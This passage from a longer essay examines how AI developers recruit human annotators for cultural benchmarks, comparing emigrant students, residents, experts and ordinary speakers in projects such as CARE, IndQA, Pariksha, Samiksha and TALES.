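To check the ratings, the researchers recruited a second group of four Chinese annotators, four Japanese and one Arab, each of whom rated answers to 75 questions. Agreement between the new and old ratings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese. By comparison, agreement among insiders judging reclaimed slurs rarely reached 0.3. The Arabic figure depends on a single extra annotator, and the researchers don't say which of the roughly 22 Arab countries that person is from. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi and colleagues criticize a similar grouping in one benchmark, which combines Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label.

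Much of this agreement probably came from the reference answers. The researchers also asked native speakers which answers they knew without looking them up. The table compares their responses with the agreement between raters' scores, measured by a correlation in which 1 means identical rankings.

| Type of question | Japanese: knew the answer | Japanese: correlation | Arab: knew the answer | Arab: correlation |
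|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, places and things | 17% | 0.99 | 70% | 0.96 |
| Proverbs, slang and literature | 23% | 0.99 | 20% | 0.97 |
| Opinions | 87% | 0.88 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Social norms | 87% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.84 |
| Everyday habits | 93% | 0.85 | 90% | 0.88 |

In both languages, raters agreed most about proverbs and cultural facts, including the subjects they knew least, so their agreement is very unlikely to have come from knowledge they brought from home. The Chinese results fit this pattern less neatly. Raters knew only about half the answers both for proverbs and literature, where agreement was highest (0.99), and for people, places and things, where it was lowest (0.84). Factual answers are also easier to mark because they are either right or wrong.

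Alpha also depends on how widely the answers vary in quality, because it compares how much raters disagree about the same answer with how much scores vary overall. Suppose each rater's scores typically stray by one point from the answer's true quality. If quality varies widely, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, alpha is roughly 2.5² / (2.5² + 1²), or 0.86. If every answer is decent and the standard deviation is only one point, the same raters get 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50. The answers in *CARE* varied widely. On Arab culture, GPT-4o gave its own answers an average of about 8 and those of the small Mistral model about 2. Raters could agree that Mistral's answers were worse without agreeing on subtler differences.

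The researchers also left out highly controversial topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab (a face veil) are exaggerated, because people's personal views on them diverge. This is sensible for a dataset of shared knowledge, but it means that the high agreement resulted partly from choosing questions on which people agree.

### What the students can't show about residents

Even without these problems, the second group could only have shown that similar people judge alike. Suppose 60% of residents of X, the invented community from the wedding example, think a guest should refuse a second helping before accepting it, but only 10% of its students abroad do. Two students would then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), while a student and a resident would agree only 42% of the time. Recruiting a hundred more students would make the result more precise, but it would still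 be the opposite of what most residents think, and the consensus model has the same weakness.

For *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025), two students born and raised in each country checked whether a list of norms represented it. In some countries both students approved every norm, which left Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, undefined. This is an extreme case of the problem with the n-word ratings.

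Agreement can be much lower when people have no reference answer. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked five people from each of 12 countries whether short conversations showed an AI behaving badly. In one conversation, a user believed in *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation of illness, and annotators had to decide whether the AI had encouraged a delusion by helping to keep a log of visits and symptoms. Agreement within a country, measured by a weighted kappa, ranged from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. The task and the measure differ from those in *CARE*, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they do show that sharing a country isn't enough to produce agreement of 0.9.

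The *CARE* researchers did not compare their raters with residents. A small comparison would be cheap. If each resident rated nine answers to each of 75 questions, that would be 675 ratings. At a minute per rating, this would take about 11 hours and cost roughly $200 per person at the $18 an hour the researchers paid. The residents would need to rate the answers without seeing the reference answers, or they might agree with the students for the same reason the students agreed with each other.

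Published comparisons of emigrant and resident annotators are hard to find. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of how models judge images, deliberately recruited five American and five mainland Chinese annotators who were fluent in both cultures. Its researchers expect that the two groups differed less than they would have if each annotator had known only one culture. This is plausible, but they didn't recruit such annotators to test it.

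### How people who leave differ from people who stay

Survey research on migrants gives some idea of what such a comparison might find. Emigrants are not a random sample of their country. An international student usually needs good grades, a foreign language, and either money or a scholarship. Values can also affect who leaves. *Do Emigrants Self-Select Along Cultural Traits?* (Docquier, Tansel and Turati, 2020) used Gallup polls from the Middle East and North Africa and found that people who intended to move to rich countries were less religious than those who didn't. Some, particularly young single women, also held more egalitarian views about gender. The paper cautions against exaggerating the effect on whole populations. But a panel of emigrants includes only people who left, so even mild selection affects the whole panel.

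The same pattern appeared in the great Scandinavian emigration to America. In *Those Who Stayed*, Anne Sofie Beck Knudsen (2019) used uncommon first names as a sign of individualism in a family and found that people from families that chose such names were more likely to leave. A developer who had asked Norwegian emigrants in Minnesota about Norway would therefore have heard from a disproportionate number of individualists.

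Moving may then change people. Norris and Inglehart (2012), in *Muslim Integration into Western Cultures*, compared Muslim migrants' views on religion, gender and sexuality with views in their countries of origin and destination. On average, the migrants' views were about halfway between the two. The migrants may have absorbed Western values, or people with such values may have been more likely to move. A survey taken after the move can't distinguish these explanations.

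For *Personal Values Before and After Migration*, Lönnqvist and colleagues (2011) questioned the same Ingrian Finns, people of Finnish descent, before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. Their values changed after the move. A follow-up two years after migration, *Rebound Effect in Personal Values* (2013), found that their values had moved back towards where they started. If students respond in a similar way, their answers could depend on whether they are recruited in their first year abroad or their third. But this was one small and unusual group of migrants, who were moving to a country they regarded as ancestral.

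Emigrants are also said to preserve customs that people at home have dropped. There is good evidence that families continue to pass on norms after they move. Fernández and Fogli (2009), in *Culture: An Empirical Investigation of Beliefs, Work, and Fertility*, used the 1970 census to study American-born daughters of immigrants and found that they tended to work more if women in their parents' home country had worked more in 1950. The study doesn't show that the home countries have since abandoned those norms.

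The simpler danger is that an annotator's knowledge of home is out of date. Someone who left China in 2010 may know how to present a red envelope of cash at a wedding but not have seen how guests use the digital red envelopes that WeChat introduced in 2014. *CARE*'s student annotators had probably left recently, so selection is a bigger concern for them than outdated knowledge. The reverse may be true for a shopkeeper who has spent thirty years abroad.

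A developer also cannot correct for emigration by assuming that emigrants are always more liberal than residents. In Turkey's 2017 referendum on giving the president more power, 51% of all voters voted yes, compared with 63% of Turkish citizens voting in Germany and about 16% of those voting in the United States. Many Turkish families in Germany descend from workers whom West Germany recruited in the 1960s and early 1970s, while the United States attracted more students and professionals. A "Turkish" panel recruited in Cologne and one recruited in Boston could therefore differ from residents of Turkey in opposite directions.

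These differences matter more when raters give their own preferences than when they report a norm. A student from Cairo who loses her faith in Atlanta may come to prefer different answers about religion, but she still knows what to say at an Egyptian funeral. Since *CARE* relies mostly on its raters' cultural knowledge, changes in their values probably did limited harm to the data. But the same students would be a poor choice for measuring what Egyptians want from a chatbot.

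### Why ask them anyway

The strongest argument for using emigrants is that they notice things residents take for granted, as the culture-shock questions suggest. A resident may be able to judge an answer about cinema tickets but not think to ask the question. Emigrants can therefore be useful for writing questions even when other people are better placed to judge the answers. In the CARE experiments, Llama answered questions about the home cultures best after training on a mixture of home and foreign questions. Contrast may therefore help models too, although the mixture could have helped because it was more varied.

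Emigrants are also easier to recruit. Prolific had hardly any eligible workers in Asia for PRISM, while a large American university has thousands of Asian students. A student on campus can discuss a confusing question with the researchers for an hour and explain an objection in English, which an anonymous worker on a fifteen-minute task can't do.

Students abroad may also speak more freely. A student in Atlanta can criticise her government or admit to disliking a family custom with less risk than her cousin at home. But Human Rights Watch (2021), in *"They Don't Understand the Fear We Have"*, interviewed students from China at Australian universities who censored themselves because classmates might report them and the authorities might then question their parents. The *CARE* researchers avoided this problem by leaving out the most sensitive topics, but they also lost much of the benefit that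 candour could have brought.

### Who counts under each rule

Researchers who want annotators with closer ties to a culture usually set an eligibility rule. The guidelines for *CARE* specified native speakers who had lived in the culture for more than five years, so someone who left at age six could qualify. Projects from 2026 used four quite different rules.

*JuICE* (2026), which collects cultural mistakes in chatbots' writing, required people to have spent at least half their lives in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. For *BANGLASOCIALBENCH*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) had six lifelong residents of Bangladesh write and check a test of manners. For *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had lived in the country for ten years and whose parents were both natives living there. Ayad and colleagues accepted people "nationally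 or ethnically affiliated" with a country.

The table applies these rules to four invented people, all of whom speak Arabic and English well and consider themselves Egyptian.

| Person | More than five years (*CARE*) | Half of life (*JuICE*) | Lifelong residence (Sijan and colleagues) | Ten years and two native parents (Tonga and colleagues) | National or ethnic tie (Ayad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
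| Student, 22, who left Cairo at 18; Egyptian parents still there | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor, 50, who left Cairo at 20; Egyptian parents still there | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cairo-born daughter of Sudanese immigrants, 30, who never left | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Londoner, 30, with Egyptian grandparents, who never lived in Egypt | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Four of the five rules would admit a student like those who rated *CARE*. The half-life rule depends heavily on age. Someone who leaves at 18 remains eligible until 36, and someone who leaves at ten is still eligible at 20 despite having known the country only as a child. This matters for *JuICE* because 28 of its 44 annotators were 24 or younger. Its abstract calls them "local residents", but the rule doesn't require them to live in the country now.

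The work did require local knowledge. In one story set in Indonesia, a model used the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, but many Indonesians associate a sudden smell of jasmine with spirits and funerals. In a story set in Bangladesh, the character went to a coffee shop, though local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Even so, annotators who met the same selection rule often disagreed. When one annotator marked an error, the second agreed 87% of the time for stories set in Bangladesh and written in Bengali, but only 64% for stories set in the United States.

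Requiring annotators to have lived in Bangladesh all their lives suits a test of everyday manners. Bangla has three words for "you", and the choice among *apni*, *tumi* and *tui* depends on age, closeness and setting. Sijan and colleagues also asked annotators to choose what Bangladeshis widely expect instead of what they themselves preferred, and agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.82. They then revised or removed ambiguous and contentious items, and dropped about 13% of their drafts. Students abroad are therefore not the only annotators who agree closely on settled questions. Read strictly, the residence rule would also exclude a Bangladeshi who spent two years working in Dubai and came home, an experience common to a great many families in the country.

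The parentage rule makes it more likely that an annotator grew up with local customs at home. But it would have excluded Kirin Narayan, whose mother was German-American, and many of Abu-Lughod's "halfies". England was one of the five countries in the study by Tonga and colleagues, and under this rule people raised in Birmingham by immigrant parents could not have judged English culture. In the 2021 census, about one in six residents of England and Wales had been born abroad.

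Strict ancestry requirements didn't guarantee agreement either. When the study's two Indonesians rated how well short stories reflected Indonesian culture, their scores correlated at 0.9 for stories in Indonesian but 0.4 for stories in English. All ten annotators had university degrees, although the study required only a secondary education.

Affiliation is the loosest rule and the hardest to apply. Nigeria has hundreds of ethnic groups but no Nigerian ethnicity, and a Hausa speaker from neighbouring Niger shares an ethnic group with millions of Nigerians. It is also unclear whether long-settled immigrants qualify. Ayad and colleagues paid each group at its country's local rate, which suggests that many annotators lived there, but the Londoner in the table would still qualify under this rule.

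A careful rule for choosing annotators can be undone by the wording of the task. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) recruited people through Prolific's nationality filter and asked them to choose the reply that best suited the culture they grew up in. A sixty-year-old who has never moved could take that to mean the manners of the 1970s. It would be clearer to ask what people there would find suitable today. A developer could also record when each annotator last lived in the country and check whether answers vary with that date.

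The best eligibility rule for annotators depends on what the developer wants to know. Someone who emigrated thirty years ago may remember proverbs and children's games as well as anyone who stayed, but may not know how friends now split a restaurant bill. If the developer wants to know what share of Egyptians would like an answer, no eligibility rule can replace a representative sample.

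## Experts or ordinary speakers: extreme speech labels and Indian language tests

Most eligibility rules for Egyptian annotators would admit both a historian of Cairo and a Cairo bus driver, so a developer still has to decide which to hire. The historian would be an elite informant, chosen for education, profession or public standing, and the driver would be an everyday informant, chosen as an ordinary member of the community. Developers have tried both kinds in India, and some projects have looked for people in between, who know a lot about one subject through their work but aren't prominent.

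### Fact-checkers as judges of extreme speech

Fact-checkers, who check whether news stories are true, are one such group. Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022), in *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, worked with 13 of them to build a dataset of 20,297 social media passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. They took the term "extreme speech" from anthropology, where it means speech that pushes the boundaries of civil language. They preferred it to "hate speech", which means different things depending on who uses it.

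Anthropologists on the team interviewed the fact-checkers about extreme speech and local affairs before choosing them. Those chosen were all local and independent of social media companies and large media corporations. Fact-checkers seemed suitable because their job brings them into contact with extreme speech, the groups that spread it and the groups it attacks. The fact-checkers helped design the labels and collected the passages themselves, including from WhatsApp groups that researchers in Munich could hardly have searched.

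One Kenyan post said people had been taught that certain horrible things happen only in Luo Nyanza. The Luo are an ethnic group and Nyanza is a province. An outsider searching for slurs would have found none, but a Kenyan reader would see that the post blames the Luo and might encourage retaliation.

The fact-checkers gave each passage one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | Recommended response | Passages |
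|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Is uncivil about a group, or about politicians, the media or the state | Moderate, but usually don't remove | 13,031 |
| Exclusionary | Calls for or implies the exclusion of a vulnerable group | Remove | 4,901 |
| Dangerous | Has a reasonable chance of triggering harm, such as ostracism or deportation | Remove | 2,365 |

A passage counted as dangerous only if it called for harm, came from a speaker with influence over the audience, reached an audience with fears or grievances to exploit, attacked a historically disadvantaged group, and spread through an influential channel.

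### Agreement about targets and disagreement about harm

A second fact-checker from the same country relabelled 2,500 passages per country. Overall, the fact-checkers agreed little on the three labels (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24) but much more on which group a passage attacked (Cohen's kappa of 0.69).

| Country | Same label from both | Alpha for the label | Kappa for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
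| Brazil | 86% | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Germany | 68% | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| India | 40% | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Kenya | 58% | 0.21 | 0.50 |

Brazil's alpha is low mainly because 93% of its passages were derogatory, so two people would agree on most of them by chance. In India, the fact-checkers really did disagree. Their labels were spread more evenly and matched 40% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 35% expected from random labeling in the same proportions. But one Indian fact-checker exchanged passages with the other three, so every Indian comparison involved that person. If they were unusually strict or lenient, the result exaggerates how much Indian fact-checkers differ.

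Agreement was lowest on dangerous speech, where the second fact-checker gave the same label as the first only 19% of the time. The design probably contributed. Someone who found a post in a WhatsApp group might know who wrote it and how many people read it, but the second fact-checker saw only the text. Three of the five conditions concern the speaker, the audience or the channel, so anyone in that position would have had to guess. The dataset also left out neutral posts, which are the easiest to agree on.

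The low agreement therefore doesn't prove that the interviews picked the wrong people. The fact-checkers' local knowledge worked well for identifying targets, which is largely a matter of fact. How much harm a post may do is harder to judge, and choosing knowledgeable people did not settle that question.

In Kenya, the two fact-checkers disagreed about what counts as a minority. The Kikuyu and Kalenjin make up about 17% and 13% of the population, but they held political power. One fact-checker called them ethnic minorities because disputes often set them against everyone else. The other disagreed because both groups are large and well represented in government. The answer affected which posts a platform should remove, because a post could count as dangerous only if its target was historically disadvantaged. After several discussions, they agreed on a new category, "large ethnic groups", and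 relabelled the affected passages. The new category became the most common target in the Kenyan data.

### What a panel of 13 can miss

The dataset's title describes listening to affected communities, but the labels came from professionals who met those communities through their work. Some may also have belonged to the groups under attack. The paper reports their gender and native language, and refers readers to a website for anything else they chose to disclose.

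The visible gaps result from having so few people. Both Kenyan fact-checkers were men, and they judged nearly 400 passages aimed at women. Four people covered India, where about 3,500 passages attacked religious minorities and 850 attacked historically oppressed castes. In the 2011 census, about 14% of Indians were Muslim and 17% belonged to the Scheduled Castes, the official term for Dalits, whom others once treated as "untouchable". Four Indians drawn at random would have had a 54% chance of including no Muslim and a 48% chance of including no Dalit.

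This problem is more serious because the fact-checkers also collected the material. If none of the four had contact with people who abuse a particular tribe, posts about that tribe might never enter the dataset, and checking the labels later would not reveal the gap. Maronikolakis and colleagues acknowledge that so few annotators may have missed some marginalised groups.

### IndQA: specialists write the test

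OpenAI chose more prominent people for IndQA, a test of how well chatbots understand Indian culture. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 experts wrote its 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The subjects range from temple architecture to everyday life. Partner organisations helped find the experts, who had to speak the relevant language and English at a native level. They included a Telugu actor with more than 750 films, a chess grandmaster, a Kannada dictionary editor and a professor specialising in Odisha's temples.

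Each expert wrote a question, an English translation, an ideal answer and a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. Other experts reviewed the material. A language model then grades a chatbot's answer by checking which criteria it meets and dividing the points earned by the total possible.

The points an expert assigns can reflect the expert's own preferences, even in what looks like a test of knowledge. In many parts of India, wedding guests give a sum ending in one, such as 501 rupees. An expert might award six points for explaining this custom and two for suggesting a suitable amount for a colleague. An answer that only explained the custom would score 75%, and one that only suggested an amount would score 25%. A guest deciding how much to give would probably reverse those weights. Both answers could be accurate, so the expert's greater knowledge doesn't settle which one is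 more useful.

OpenAI also kept only the questions that most of its strongest models at the time failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room to measure progress, but it favours difficult questions over common ones. OpenAI reports that its models have improved significantly on IndQA but still have substantial room to improve. It warns that the selection may disadvantage its own models relative to other companies' models, and that scores in different languages aren't comparable because the questions differ.

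### Pariksha and Samiksha: speakers compare answers

A year earlier, Microsoft researchers had turned to ordinary speakers. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages with the help of Karya, an Indian company that pays people for data work. Karya recruits in every state and focuses on rural and marginalised communities. Its workers did the task on smartphones, so it was open to many people whom PRISM would have excluded because it required a laptop or desktop.

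Workers read a question and two answers, chose the better one or declared a tie, and recorded a spoken explanation. They also graded individual answers for language, quality and invented facts. Three people judged each item and the majority decided. The resulting judgments, about 90,000 in all, covered only 20 questions per language, ten of them about culture. One of the cultural questions, in Telugu, was why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

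Three workers comparing two answers agreed moderately well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57 on questions about health and finance and 0.50 on cultural ones. GPT-4, which judged the same pairs, agreed with them less on culture (0.44) than on the other subjects (0.55). GPT-4 also picked a winner too often. When workers had found invented facts in both answers, it still preferred one 87% of the time, compared with 53% for the workers. A small manual check suggested that the workers liked friendly answers with colloquial language and examples. Asking only linguistics professors might not have revealed this useful information about what people want from a chatbot.

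In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) let such speakers write the questions too. In the pilot for their Samiksha project, they first interviewed five civil society organisations that work on health about what people need to know and what could go wrong. Fifteen Karya workers then wrote health questions in Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam and rated the answers of three chatbots. Automated judges gave very stable scores within a narrow range, while the workers varied their scores more and picked up more on small differences in language and fact.

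*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes the full version, which has more than 23,000 questions in 11 languages on health, law, education and finance, and 150,000 human assessments of 17 models. In one question, someone can't speak freely to her gynaecologist because the doctor tells her mother everything, and she wants to see another doctor without causing awkwardness. A medical expert could write an excellent question about symptoms without thinking of this one. Other researchers have adopted the method. *UPDESH* (2025) used 4,399 questions collected in the same way for nearly 92,000 comparisons between models.

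Experts still played a large part in Samiksha. Civil society organisations chose the topics and helped to develop the scoring criteria. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* adds that the team took a sample of workers' ratings back to experts and confirmed that the two groups' judgments aligned. This is reassuring about medical accuracy, but it is less helpful if the point of asking ordinary people is to learn where they disagree with experts, because any such disagreement would count as a fault in the ratings.

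AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, takes a more open approach with its Indic LLM-Arena, which ranks models using judgments from the public. Open participation means no recruiter chooses who takes part, but the participants can still be a narrow group. OpenAssistant's volunteers, for example, were mostly young and male.

### TALES: residents look for mistakes in stories

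In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked 108 native speakers from 71 cities, towns and villages to look for errors in chatbot-written stories about their own region. They recruited the speakers through AI4Bharat, which had tested their language skills in interviews. Each person read five stories set in a place they knew well, in English or one of 13 Indian languages, and marked anything wrong or misleading. The researchers call these readers "experts" to recognise their lived experience, though most other projects would call them ordinary speakers.

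The readers found at least one problem in 88% of the stories and more than five per story on average. One reader noticed that a story misplaced the statue of Paona Brajabashi, a hero of Manipur. Participants in an earlier part of the study had objected to chicken on sale beside the Golden Temple in Amritsar, where selling meat would violate religious custom, and to a Hindu temple whose priest was called Father Thomas. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people typically had one more problem than stories set in the largest cities. Finding a published authority on each of those small places would be difficult, but a resident can spot the mistakes easily.

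The 88% also includes bad grammar and faulty logic, however, so it is not a rate of cultural errors. Linguistic errors were the most common kind in Indian languages. Readers marked an average of 0.8 outright cultural inaccuracies per English story. Only one person read each story, so a single objection counted as an error. The study also had no stories by Indian authors for comparison, and readers told to find mistakes would probably have found some in those too.

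Bhagat and colleagues turned the readers' corrections into 1,683 short-answer questions. The chatbots answered 77% of the English questions correctly and 60% of those in Indian languages, so many of the errors in the stories didn't come from missing knowledge. A chatbot may give the right answer when asked which meal a dish belongs to, but include the dish in the wrong meal when writing a story.

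### Caste, class and English among the annotators

In India, a person's caste, schooling and fluency in English can affect what she knows about a custom and whether she hears about annotation work. The projects collected or reported different information about the people they hired.

| Project | People | Background reported or requested |
|---|---|---|
| IndQA | 261 specialists | Language and English; professions of some |
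| Pariksha | Karya workers | Native language only |
| Samiksha pilot | 15 Karya workers | Age, gender and education |
| TALES, naming the types of error | 24 people at one academic institution | Region; optionally religion, gender and caste |
| TALES, reading the stories | 108 native speakers | Region; optionally age, gender and religion |

Microsoft's page about *PARIKSHA* describes the workers as people who "represent the average Indian". The researchers can't show this, because they collected no information about income, caste, education or place of residence. Karya focuses on rural and marginalised people, so some of them probably took part. But the people who accept one job can differ from Karya's workforce as a whole, just as the participants in any one study differ from Prolific's members.

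The Samiksha pilot shows how large such a difference can be. Of its 15 workers, 14 had studied at undergraduate level or above, all were between 19 and 36, and all used chatbots regularly. Hamna and colleagues call them representative end users. They may resemble many of India's current chatbot users, but most Indian adults have never been to university. The civil society organisations were supposed to bring in the concerns of poor and rural people, though a health worker's account of villagers' worries differs from the villagers' own questions, especially on subjects they hide from health workers.

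Requiring English excludes more people than any formal rule about class. About one Indian in ten reported speaking it in the 2011 census, and those who speak it well have usually had a better or more expensive education. IndQA needed bilingual experts because each question came with an English translation that others could check, and Meta's Community Alignment had a similar requirement. Translators could do that work instead, at some extra cost, so that a temple musician who speaks only Tamil could write questions about temple music.

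TALES relied on English at an earlier stage. Before the 108 readers started work, 24 people at an academic institution read English stories and described what was wrong with them. Those in the focus groups also discussed the stories in English. Seventeen of the 24 participants were men, and the average age was about 24. Researchers sorted the participants' comments into seven types of error, such as clichés and unlikely scenarios, which the readers later used. Readers could report new kinds of problems by marking them as "other", but the students' complaints determined which problems the training covered.

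Caste may have mattered in one example from the same study. A participant said that the Kashi Yatra, a wedding ritual in which the groom pretends to renounce the world, was not part of "our culture". Many Brahmins in southern India, who rank at the top of the traditional caste order, perform it. Two neighbours from the same town could disagree about whether a story with this ritual contains an error, and both could be right about their own families. Matching readers to stories by town would not help a developer detect this.

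### What experts can do that ordinary speakers can't

Specialists are most useful when a question depends on texts, law or history. Rifat, Safir and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Annotation, and Meaning-Making*, studied a Bangladeshi team that had labelled 6,046 YouTube comments about religious violence. The six annotators, three Hindus and three Muslims, came from one university's computer science department. When one of them didn't understand an Islamic term, they searched for it and read one or two English-language websites with no connection to South Asia. The team consulted no Hindu or Muslim scholar, because its leaders thought the task was only to decide whether the words were violent. A scholar could have told them when a phrase is a common prayer and when it is a threat.

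Professional experience can also improve practical advice. The Collective Intelligence Project gives the example of a woman who tells a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her and that she wants to be safe without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English with a section of a law. Any Hindi speaker could see that the reply is cold and in the wrong language, but fewer would know that a court can order the husband not to harm her without imprisoning him, as legal organisations would tell her. The best answer would give her this information in the mixture of languages she uses.

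Experts may also know more about regional variation. A resident may not know that people in the next district do the opposite of what her own town does, while a dictionary editor has spent years collecting such differences. When two people checked the same questions from TALES, they agreed on whether a question had a single unambiguous answer only 69% of the time. Someone who had studied several regions might have noticed more of the alternatives.

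But studying a community is different from living in it. Munir and colleagues cite research in which community members marked more tweets from vulnerable people in Chicago as aggressive than student annotators did. They conclude that the students underestimated the aggression, and they attribute the difference to the residents' wish to protect their community. That wish might also have led residents to overestimate the aggression. Either way, a developer who hired only the students would not have known that residents saw a threat.

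### Elite capture

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò gives a more general reason to distrust prominent spokespeople in *Elite Capture* (2022). The term comes from research on development aid, where a village's better-off families take control of money meant for everyone. Táíwò argues that the same thing happens to attention and authority. People who want to do right by a marginalised group often defer to whichever member is in the room. But schools, employers and immigration rules already determine who gets into the room, and those who do are usually the group's most advantaged members. Táíwò says that others may mistake him, a Nigerian American professor, for a voice of the oppressed.

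IndQA's recruitment fits this description closely. Experts needed professional recognition, excellent English and some link to OpenAI's partners, all of which favour people who already had advantages. The questions may be accurate about classical dance and literature but leave out the customs of people whom universities and newspapers have rarely studied. Keesing made a similar complaint about Westernised elites in the Pacific.

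OpenAI could reply that it wanted knowledge, not a representative sample. This is convincing for chess and architecture, since a grandmaster doesn't have to be typical of India to write a good question about chess. It is less convincing for everyday life, where being typical is part of what makes someone knowledgeable, and for the grading points, which depend on what a person finds useful. A developer could reasonably let the dictionary editor write questions about Kannada and let a wider group decide which parts of an answer matter most.

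Elite informants don't always hold elite opinions. One of IndQA's experts is a Tamil writer who campaigns for equality between castes, and probably knows more about caste discrimination than many randomly chosen Tamils. Táíwò's argument gives a reason to check whether such a person would misrepresent poorer people, though it doesn't show that they would. One way to check is to ask people without degrees to review a sample of the questions.

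Hiring ordinary speakers doesn't prevent elite capture either. The selection may just be less visible, as it was in the Samiksha pilot, where a company that focuses on marginalised workers supplied 14 people educated to undergraduate level or above. A rural graduate with a smartphone may be poor by a developer's standards but still belong to one of the best-educated families in her village.

Táíwò proposes worrying less about whom to defer to and more about what a project achieves. His example is Flint, Michigan, where residents found that their tap water was contaminated with lead and worked with scientists who could prove it. Above all, they needed clean water. By this standard, an Indian health chatbot should be judged by whether villagers can get advice they understand and can follow. Developers would need experts to check that the advice is safe and villagers to try it out. Neither group's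 approval would be enough, and developers could find out whether the chatbot worked without deciding who represents the village.

### When labelling rules silence insiders

Even if a developer hires the right people, the instructions can stop them from using what they know. *The disciplinary soul of AI* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a room in Bangladesh where six annotators, again three Hindus and three Muslims, rated more than 4,000 online posts about religious conflict. The work was observed by the team of Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Most of the annotators were students from poor families who needed the money, and a recruiter walked between the desks.

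Annotators had to rate how toxic each post was from one to ten. One post said that the hijab and peace don't go together and that people should choose one and ban the other. Under the rules, annotators had to check whether the post explicitly threatened anyone with physical harm or attacked a named group for its race or religion. It did neither, so the rules pointed to a score of two or three. According to Ahmed, the annotator recognised the post as the kind of statement that has come before real killings. The dataset would record her as a native speaker from the right community, but her score would misrepresent her judgment.

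Ahmed argues that this is how AI development excludes religious understanding. The categories are presented as neutral but come from a secular, Western view of harm, and annotators gradually learn to give the expected answers. Majority voting then removes much of the remaining dissent. Pariksha made some effort to reach marginalised workers, but it also settled each comparison by majority vote among three annotators.

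The essay is persuasive about the hijab post, but its evidence there is one annotator's reaction as Ahmed understood it. His only statistic is that changing the labellers' faiths and backgrounds changes a machine's classification 14% of the time, and he doesn't explain how this was measured. He also gives no baseline, such as the 19% of CREHate posts on which two random panels disagreed.

The Bangladeshi project that Rifat, Ahmed and colleagues studied shows in more detail how rules can have this effect. The team found its videos by looking for incidents of religious violence, but none of its five categories mentioned religion. Four of them came from a 1990 paper on cultural violence by the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung. Neither of the project's two leaders had consciously worked with a category for faith, because they were unsure how to validate one. Annotators gave each comment a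 number from 0 to 4 without seeing the video it came from. They disagreed on more than 1,200 comments, often ones with religious language, and the leaders settled these by majority. They referred the hardest cases to an "expert", who was one of the leaders.

Poverty and supervision seem to have mattered much less here than in Ahmed's account. The annotators said they had enough time, and the leaders moved the deadline when exams came up. Some found the numbers convenient. They left out their religious knowledge because their computer science training had taught them to be objective. Rifat and colleagues also found that Muslim annotators rated some comments against Hindus as more violent than other annotators did, possibly to compensate for their own suspected bias. A recruiter who balances a panel by religion to get each side's view may not get it, because conscientious annotators may deliberately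 hold back their own views or compensate for them.

Different labels might solve this problem, though better pay would not. Under the extreme speech dataset's definitions, an attack on an abstract idea counts as exclusionary if it implies excluding the people associated with that idea. The hijab post fits this definition well, so the same woman could have reported what she saw and recommended removing the post. The Kenyan fact-checkers could also add a category when the existing ones were inadequate. A developer can also ask for a written or spoken reason with each label, as Pariksha and TALES did, but the reasons help only if someone reads them before the minority's labels are discarded by majority vote.

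There are also good reasons for narrow rules. If annotators may treat any hostile remark about a religious practice as a threat, a platform could end up removing posts by Muslim women who criticise the hijab. In the YouTube project, a Muslim woman gave a high violence score to a comment telling female journalists to wear the hijab, because she felt it threatened her own right to choose. She and the woman in Ahmed's essay both drew on their knowledge as Muslims, but they objected to opposite kinds of pressure. A rule that let both of them explain their scores would have to allow for more than one Muslim view.

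Ahmed wants religious scholars and community elders to help decide how AI systems represent their faith, and wants annotators to become partners in the work. Scholars would have helped the students who searched the web for Islamic terms. But senior religious authorities are often older men, and some would disagree with the woman who defended her right to choose what to wear. If they alone wrote the rules, she might again have to enter a number she didn't agree with.

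## Communities that claim collective authority: Māori language data

The annotators in Bangladesh worked with categories that other people had chosen. Te Hiku Media, a small Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has tried to keep such choices within the community. It collected recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language, and used them to build its own software. It also decides who else may use the recordings and the software. Five iwi, or tribes, own Te Hiku collectively.

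These are speech data, used to teach a computer what Māori sounds like, and they contain no judgments about which chatbot answer is better. They are still relevant to preference data because Te Hiku, unlike most projects, can show that it has a mandate.

### Where Te Hiku's authority comes from

Te Hiku began broadcasting in 1990, after a long campaign to save the Māori language. From 1867 the law had required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some schools beat children who spoke Māori. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), the share of Māori who spoke the language later fell from 90% to 12% within a generation.

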